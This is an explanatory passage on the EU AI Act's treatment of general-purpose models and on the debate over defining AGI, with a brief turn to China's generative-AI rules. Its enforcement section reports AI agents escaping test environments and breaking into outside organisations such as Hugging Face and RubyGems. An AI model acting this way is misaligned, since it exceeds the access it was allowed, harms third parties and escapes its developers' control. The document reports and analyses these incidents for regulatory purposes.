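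The Council of the EU adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. Governments kept the French idea of applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but did not agree on how to adapt the requirements. The Commission would decide that after consulting the public and studying the likely effects. This answered some of the industry's complaints.

Members of the European Parliament adopted a different version in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. They wrote rules for "foundation models", which they defined much as the Stanford researchers had. All developers of these models would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to check their data sources, test each model and register it in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images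 would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

These duties were an important change because they applied to the model itself, so a developer would owe them even if nobody used the model for hiring or policing. Parliament also changed the definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 definition covered software that pursued "human-defined objectives", while Parliament's referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The new wording, which lawmakers kept in the final Act, suits language models better because nobody specifies in advance the tasks they will learn.

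Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate applications, and developers to follow codes of conduct that initially carried no penalties. France and Germany each hoped that a young domestic company, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, would compete with the American laboratories. France had written duties for developers into the Council's draft eighteen months earlier, but now resisted them. Industry associations also objected. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) criticized "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions".

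The three governments had a point, because good tests for foundation models barely existed and a law that demanded particular tests might soon have been out of date. But a code without penalties would have bound only the companies that chose to follow it. The negotiators compromised on 8 December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and only developers of the most capable models would have heavier ones. Developers could still use codes to show that they were complying with the law.

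### Who answers for a hiring tool?

Suppose a large company develops a language model and sells access to it. A second company uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. The model gives lower marks to people with a gap in their employment history, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The three companies would have had the following duties under the Slovenian and French drafts and the final Act.

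| Text | Model developer | Maker of the hiring tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | None, because the model has no intended purpose | All duties of a high-risk provider | Duties of a user |
| French draft, May 2022 | Many high-risk requirements, unless exempt | All duties of a high-risk provider | Duties of a user |
| Final Act, 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models, plus systemic-risk duties if they apply | All duties of a high-risk provider | Duties of a deployer |

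The toolmaker has the heaviest duties in every version, and the argument was mostly about how much help it could demand from the developer. The Slovenian draft would have made the toolmaker answer for the bias without giving it any right to information about the model. The toolmaker could have detected the bias by running thousands of invented CVs through the tool, but it could not have traced the bias to the training data or corrected it there. It might have had to rely on filtering the results.

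Under the French draft, the developer would also have had to look for bias in its data, because hiring was one of the model's possible uses. If the developer had excluded hiring in its instructions, whether this duty applied would have depended on whether it had reason to expect customers to ignore the exclusion.

The final Act falls between these two positions. The developer must give the toolmaker enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, but doesn't have to examine its data for bias in hiring. The toolmaker must test for such bias and correct it. The employer must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool to help make decisions about them.

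The results are odder when no toolmaker is involved. Suppose a manager at a small firm pastes forty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. Under the final Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk also becomes its provider. Read literally, this could require the firm to write technical documentation for a chatbot it knows almost nothing about. The Slovenian draft would have had much the same effect. Few small employers would be likely to comply, and regulators would probably struggle to find those that did not.

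### How the Act defines a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. It must also be possible to build the model into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

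In the French draft, a general-purpose system was one its provider intended to perform general functions. The final definition depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by understating the model's abilities. The model must also be able to do many different tasks, whereas a single task with many uses was enough before. This definition is closer to what researchers mean by generality, but it falls far short of AGI because it does not require comparing the model with a person.

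The Act does not define "significant" or "competently", and a model's range depends on how well it must do each task, as with the scale devised by Morris and colleagues. The European Commission (2024) cites the Act's preamble, which suggests that a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters, or adjustable values, and its developers trained it on a large amount of data by a method that needs no hand-labelled examples. This is a low threshold, since the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters but did few tasks well.

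Lawmakers also separated models from systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built on it, with an interface and perhaps other software. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model inside it may also run inside tools for hiring and tax advice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the law regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. Lawmakers could therefore keep regulating finished products by their intended purpose, since a hiring tool has a clear purpose even if the model inside it has none.

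Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption partly addresses the industry's complaint of 2022.

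### The presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

Additional duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model meets the legal test if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since these capabilities are difficult to measure, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

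A developer can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross this threshold. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ word-pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Using twice as much text would put the model above it.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notification, it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. For instance, it might show that training went badly and the model performs far below the best ones. The developer has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the extra duties apply. The developer can ask for a reassessment later if it has new reasons.

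The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, lists criteria for doing so, including the number of users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Act thus considers autonomy and range separately. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. Other governments have chosen different thresholds, and many critics doubt that training compute is a good measure of danger.

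A developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks, including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. These risks don't depend on what the developer says the model is for. In 2018 the House of Lords committee thought the real risks of AI were more mundane than discussions of superintelligent machines suggested. The AI Act, which was in force six years later, covered both bias in hiring and loss of human control.

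### What the Commission's guidelines added

The definition still left developers unsure whether a smaller model was general-purpose. On 18 July 2025 the European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which offer a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. It also matches the preamble's figure of a billion parameters, assuming a very large amount of training text. By the usual estimate, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion word-pieces to reach 10²³ FLOP.

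The figure is only indicative. The Commission says that a model above it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Models for playing chess or predicting the weather are also outside the definition, however large they are. The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022 had listed speech recognition among the functions of general-purpose AI, but by 2025 a speech recogniser was a standard example of a model too narrow to count.

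The EU AI Act distinguishes between narrow and general AI, but a model can count as general with far less than human ability. Even if a large chess model and a large language model need the same amount of computation, only the language model's developer must meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, though this threshold is only indicative. If the maker of the hiring tool trained a model of 10¹¹ parameters further on 100,000 CVs of a thousand word-pieces each, one pass through them would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴, or about 33,000 times as much. Almost every company that adapts a model for its own product will therefore be responsible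 only for the product.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, which have the final word on what the Act means. Developers can also follow a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western laboratories signed it, though Meta did not. According to the Parliament's briefing, following the code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that following official technical standards would. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for such standards for general-purpose models.

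### The delays of 2026

The rules based on intended purpose were the original core of the Act, but they have been slower to take effect than the rules for models. The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The bodies that write European technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, so companies still lacked detailed instructions on how to comply. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, the late standards and slow preparations by national governments had created a heavier burden than lawmakers expected.

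According to the National Law Review, the duties for employment, education, credit and other listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the delay to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates (A&O Shearman, 2026). Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the standards may be late again. Only one of the standards for AI systems had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give more time.

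The delay reverses the positions in the hiring example, because in December 2026 the model's developer already has enforceable duties, while the toolmaker and the employer have another year before their high-risk duties apply. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until August 2027 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). Until the high-risk duties apply, a woman whom the tool treats unfairly has to rely mainly on older laws against discrimination and on data protection law.

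The amendments also address the problem of purpose in two different ways. The first relies on purpose even more heavily. A part of a product counts as a "safety component" if it has a safety function, which under the amendments it has only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A part still counts, whatever its provider intended, if its failure would endanger people or property.

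In the other, they looked beyond the provider's intended purpose. A new ban covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It applies to systems intended for this and to any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without reasonable safeguards. The developer of a general image generator is therefore not exempt just because it intended the product for other uses. It must have reasonable and adequate safeguards, but it need not prevent every conceivable misuse. This resembles the test of foreseeable use in liability law, and it works better here than for a chatbot's medical advice because lawmakers named one particular harm.

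### Enforcement and the escaped agents

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, 3% would be €600 million. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 people. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer, so the maker of the hiring tool could complain if it did not receive the information it needs.

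The Act's first big test concerns models that were not yet on the market. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then said that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the replies.

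Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider puts it on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Joana Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. That timing suits a hiring tool, which can't reject anyone until an employer uses it, but an agent that can break into other companies' computers may be dangerous as soon as its developer runs it.

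The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission can cite a sentence in the Act's preamble which states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the next sentence, which the companies can cite, repeats that the definition does not cover models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

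The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The attack on a real company took the tests into the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic would reply that they never planned a trial outside the laboratory and that attacking strangers was not the purpose of their models. The Act's original assumption that a system has an intended purpose thus makes it harder to apply the exception to an accident with a general-purpose model.

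The companies seem to have the better reading of the text for a model that never reaches the market. The Commission's position is stronger for a model that a developer later releases, because the developer should then be able to show how it handled risks throughout development. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that officials may take a similar view and treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. They have already applied the Act to one accident in testing. According to Soares, Brussels acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required, after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

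Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its powers over the market may achieve little, because it can't withdraw a model that nobody has released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and was using another. A fine would still penalize the company, but only after the damage had occurred. Pandit wants regulators to specify which precautions they can demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

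## Did general-purpose models break the distinction?

Between 2016 and 2019, governments sorted AI into existing systems that did one or a few jobs and hypothetical systems that could do nearly all jobs. Foundation models fit neither description because they do many jobs, some very well and some badly. EU lawmakers created a category for them that requires "significant generality" but not human-level ability. Some people in the industry now say that general AI has arrived, while other researchers deny that these models are general at all. They disagree about where the models' range of abilities comes from and how to measure it.

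### How predicting text produces breadth

Developers first train a language model on one narrow-sounding task, which is to predict the next word-piece in a text. The model assigns a probability to every word-piece that might come next, and training software adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the one that did. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct piece. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Developers repeat this process over trillions of word-pieces.

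The text is so varied that many skills reduce the penalty. Arithmetic helps after "17 × 6 =", French helps when a French translation follows an English paragraph, and some medical knowledge helps in the middle of a case report. A user can call on these skills with a prompt, a piece of text that the desired answer would follow. Early models often needed a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three English sentences with their French translations, before a fourth English sentence to translate. Developers now train models further on good answers to instructions and on problems whose solutions software can check, so a plain request is usually enough.

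AlphaGo learned from a much narrower range of material. Its input was the position of the stones on a Go board, and its output was a choice among the board's 361 points and an estimate of who was winning. It learned from millions of positions in games between strong players, then from games against itself. More training could not have taught it to translate a sentence, because it could not take text as input. In late 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning method. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the general method still produced narrow systems that could each play only one game.

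Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that predicting text differs in kind from playing Go. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that he has suggested language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models, whereas in people, brain damage can take away language and leave the ability to do mathematics or compose music. The variety of the text probably matters as much as the prediction task, though, because a model that learned to predict only chess notation would be a chess program.

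A company can also sell a broad model as a narrow product without making the model any narrower. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right prompts they could use all of GPT-3's other abilities through the game. This couldn't have happened with a system built only to read X-rays, because it has no other abilities to use.

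### The three signs of 2016

Researchers had told the White House council to watch for three signs that general AI was approaching: success at broader and less structured tasks, one method replacing many, and learning that transfers from one task to another. By late 2026, developers had made substantial but uneven progress on all three.

The evidence on broad tasks is strongest for work done on a computer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a demonstration where it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). These tasks are varied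 and loosely specified in the way the researchers of 2016 had in mind. However, companies choose their own demonstrations, and Fried cautions that nobody yet knew how well Astra would avoid critical errors in real work.

The researchers' own milestone, though, was a robot that could do routine housecleaning as well as a person, and progress toward it has been poor. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. An official waiting for that milestone would have missed the progress AI made on computer tasks.

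The second sign appeared early. In 2016, translation, image recognition and question answering each had their own methods, but a single pretrained model now does all three. The unification is incomplete, since specialised programs still play the best chess, and Agüera y Arcas points out that language models use other software for tasks they do poorly, much as a person uses a calculator. Still, the council's view of narrow AI as a collection of separate problems with separate solutions no longer holds for work with text and images.

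Whether learning transfers depends on when it happens. What a model learns in training clearly carries over to tasks that its developers never set. One demanding test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 game-like environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. By September, according to the AGI Society, Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person.

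Models mostly don't carry over what they work out in one task to the next. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, notes that Astra invented its own notation to keep track of unfamiliar environments, then lost it when the task ended. A person who finds a good trick in one puzzle tries it on the next, but an AI agent can do something similar only if it or its users save notes and include them in a later prompt.

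The council's advisers were also wrong about the order in which AI would gain breadth and competence. In the answer that MIRI reproduces, those who looked for broader tasks expected general AI to emerge by "gradually broadening the capabilities of Narrow AI systems", with developers starting from a system that excelled at one task and adding others. Language models gained breadth first. GPT-3 attempted almost anything that someone could put into words, and did much of it badly. Its successors added some range, such as images and sound, but the larger change was that they did the same tasks far better. This undermined the old distinction more than anything else about general-purpose models, because the government definitions had treated breadth as the last and hardest thing that AI would achieve.

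### Counting tasks and grading them

Once systems that could do many tasks were common, regulators needed a way to judge how general each one was. The EU's drafts gave them little help. According to Uuk and colleagues, the Council's 2022 definition of general-purpose AI was so loose that it might have covered linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under that definition and another 13% were unsure.

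Uuk and colleagues examined four tests that might do better. The simplest is to count the distinct tasks a system can do. One proposal would have called a system general-purpose if people could reasonably foresee it doing ten or more tasks from an official EU list. But the count depends on how the list's writers divide up work. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, and groups work into about 300 broader activities. It treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising on" them as two tasks. A developer who wanted to stay under a limit of ten would argue for counting the broader activities. A regulator would also have to keep adding tasks as people invented new ones.

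Counting tasks also ignores how well a system does them. A crude autocomplete program can in principle finish any report, since it can always suggest another word. Uuk and colleagues therefore considered a performance test, which would count only the tasks a system does well enough. This test would require a benchmark and a pass mark for every task, and developers might understate what their systems can do to avoid regulation.

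The test of adaptability measures how easily a system takes on a task it was not built for, after a few examples or a plain instruction. AI Dungeon passes, although its makers gave it one purpose, and a face-recognition program fails, because no instruction will make it recognise birds. Uuk and colleagues warn that some systems without a fixed purpose can't adapt in this way, so the test would miss them.

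Their last test is emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers make a model larger. A network with a hundred billion parameters may be able to do things that the same design with one billion cannot, and its makers may discover some of these abilities only when a user happens to try the right prompt. Emergence is a good reason to be careful with large models but a poor test of generality. Nobody can apply the test before the model exists, and a model that has shown no surprising abilities may still have some that no user has found.

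"Levels of AGI", a paper by Morris and colleagues also published in 2023, used a grid instead of a single cut-off. The grid had a narrow and a general column, and a row for each level of performance. The lowest level, "emerging", meant about as good as an unskilled person. The paper had examples for every level of narrow AI, with grammar checkers rated expert and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, rated superhuman. In the general column, it placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "emerging AGI" and left every higher level empty. It added that the best language models were already competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, so the same model belonged in one box for its essays and in another for its overall abilities.

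The grid improved on "narrow or general" because it allowed for systems that are broad but mediocre. But Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks a general system would have to do, so two careful people could place Astra in different cells.

### A score out of 100

In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) made the most detailed attempt to supply such a list. It defined AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists built over a century by giving people batteries of tests and working out statistically which abilities vary together. They adapted tests for each ability and gave each a tenth of the total score. Some questions are easy, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Another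 asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, to test whether the model will point out that there was no such campaign.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
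| Recalling what it knows, accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory because neither could keep what it learned in one conversation and use it weeks later. Hendrycks and colleagues think that developers disguise this with "capability contortions", such as having a model process an enormous amount of text at once. That works for an afternoon's work but becomes slow and expensive over weeks. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for these two models, not for the much stronger models of late 2026.

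Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind with no long-term memory is not general, however good its mathematics. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here each s is the score for one ability. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores lower the result more. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 falls from his starting figure of 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

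Fourati's objection is sound, but his numbers depend heavily on how he handles zeros. The formula breaks down when a score is zero and p is zero or negative, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, he gives GPT-5 16%. If he had counted its long-term memory as 1% instead of nearly zero, the result would have been about 39%. He also supported his measure by noting that 24% was close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning test from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. By the following spring, newer models were scoring near the maximum on that test.

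Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a total score could mislead, and they recommended publishing the whole profile of abilities. Several groups have since done so. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted a standard IQ test and found models at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st in perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 only four points out of ten for working memory. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since Hendrycks and colleagues also tested memory for sounds and long videos.

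*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and treats a score above the human median on all ten as an important level. Most people would not reach this level, although it may sound like the ability of an ordinary person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. The faculties are related, so the actual share would be higher, but still less than half.

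### Brilliant and unreliable

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after the problem had been open for 167 years. Yet AI systems have failed at far simpler tasks. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of visual reasoning and visual search, which include recognising a rotated shape and finding the way through a maze. Models have also struggled with long tasks. In Vending-Bench, a deliberately simple simulation of running a business, every model tested had some runs in which it failed and never recovered, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

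Small error rates add up over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. 虎嗅网 reports a similar effect in measurements of Astra, which could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if a success rate of 50% was acceptable, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes if the rate had to be 80%. The same article describes a shop in San Francisco whose AI manager fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without question. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

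Human experts have uneven abilities too, and a mathematician who can't cook is still generally intelligent. But the models combine abilities in unusual ways. An employer can safely assume that a person capable of original mathematics can also count the objects in a photograph, but the same assumption about a model may be wrong. Some of the gaps are shrinking. GPT-4 scored zero for vision, hearing and reasoning about new problems, while GPT-5 scored between four and seven out of ten for each. Still, a customer who relies on an agent needs it to get the task right on the attempt that matters.

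### Has general AI arrived?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, then declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, noted that neither man had given a definition or a test.

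OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra does not appear to meet this definition. Figures from 虎嗅网 suggest that it fails about half the time on tasks of around 12 hours, and a person who failed that often would struggle to keep most jobs. Much valuable work is also physical, and robots still fail at most household tasks.

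Agüera y Arcas has a better argument for the same conclusion, because he defines the term. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that AGI was already here, since models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This argument is consistent and fits the history of the technology, but it means that "AGI" covers some quite weak systems, including the one inside AI Dungeon, and no longer implies matching human abilities.

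Others treat generality as a matter of degree, with no single date on which it arrives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five degrees, and Hendrycks and colleagues use percentages. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" on the scale. That seems right as a description, since nothing in the table of abilities suggests a sudden change of kind at 57 points or at 80.

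Goertzel nevertheless thinks that current models lack something essential. He said that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it had no creative spark. The first point is a weak objection, because AGI only has to match people, but the lack of creativity is more serious. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet and would learn far more from far less. This is a fair criticism of how models learn, but a machine that needed that much data could still match people at every task.

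Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets the most demanding condition for AGI, which is that it be capable of original thought. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* interview, reports that he regards rising scores on standard tests as optimisation for narrow tasks. He has instead proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 to see whether it arrives at Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. He still expects AGI within two or three years.

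Einstein's test is a strange standard for general intelligence, since nearly every human would fail it, but it does identify a real gap. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the mathematical results of November. Proving a famous conjecture is original work, but someone else has already decided that the conjecture is worth proving, whereas Einstein in 1905 had to see that the ordinary idea of time was the problem.

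People who define AGI differently will go on disagreeing about whether it exists, however good the machines become. In the definitions listed by 虎嗅网, OpenAI measures economic value, the researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind compares mental abilities with people's, and Anthropic looks at how far AI speeds up research. The article's conclusion that people would have stopped arguing if anyone had really built AGI is therefore unconvincing. As a modest remedy, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that anyone who claims to have built AGI should first state their definition. It finds that the systems tested in 2025 did not meet the standard of a well-educated adult, because that standard requires matching such a person across the whole range of abilities.

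### What a regulator could do with each answer

Even if Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, his announcement changed no company's duties in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the American government's review of the model was voluntary and that the European Commission could use its power to evaluate the model only once it was on the market. Neither depended on whether Astra was AGI. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If a law had applied to "AGI", a remark at a press briefing would have determined whether it took effect. Regulators would hardly want that, because companies would then claim or deny the label depending on which suited them.

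If generality is a matter of degree, a regulator can set a threshold, but has to defend both where it is set and how generality is measured. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-5 would be general by the ordinary average and well short of it by Fourati's measure, though the test results are practically the same. Legislators often set arbitrary thresholds, such as speed limits and voting ages, and these work because everyone agrees on how to measure speed and age, but there is no agreed way yet to measure generality. The EU's definition doesn't use a score, which leaves officials and courts to decide what "significant" means.

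A regulator who believes that models still lack something essential may be tempted to wait until they have it. Hassabis opposes most of the rules currently proposed. He told the *Journal* that it is a mistake to regulate what we don't yet fully understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than too little. But a model may not need the missing ability to cause the harm that a regulator is trying to prevent. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which Fried explains as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An agent with that ability could break into a hospital's network even if it could not have discovered relativity.

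The remaining answer is to measure particular abilities instead of asking whether a system is general. OpenAI's own decisions are consistent with this approach. Because of one measured ability, the company slowed Astra's release for more safety testing and restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Employers can do something similar for ordinary work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates each system's strength in eight areas and finds similar patterns across systems, with language, factual memory and social understanding among the strongest areas and planning among the weakest. A manager could reasonably use such a system to draft letters but hesitate to let it schedule work on a building site.

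Separate measures also have problems. A model's score depends on the software around it, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, so an official who tests a model with basic tools may badly underestimate what a customer can do with better ones. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the opposite worry from independent researchers, who warn that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. Regulators can also test only for abilities that somebody has thought of.

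A regulator still needs to know roughly how broad a system is, because that affects what it should be tested for. Nobody has to check whether a chess program can write a convincing phishing email or explain how to culture a virus, because it has no way to do either. The developer of a model that has learned from most of the internet has to check for both, and for abilities that nobody has thought to list. "Narrow" is therefore still useful in law as a reason to exempt a system from tests it could not fail. Classifying a system as "general" gives the regulator a reason to keep testing it, but doesn't predict what the tests will find.

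## How do other laws single out powerful AI?

Few legislators outside the EU tried to measure generality when deciding which AI their new rules covered. China's rules depend on what a system produces. South Korea's safety duties for the most powerful systems depend mainly on training compute, while American states combine compute with the developer's revenue. Some lawmakers have tried to define dangerous models by what they can do, but have usually ended up using a number that is easier to check.

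### Systems that generate content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. They define generative AI as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. They apply to anyone who uses this technology to offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a university that builds a model only for its own research is exempt. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of the service's algorithm with the authorities.

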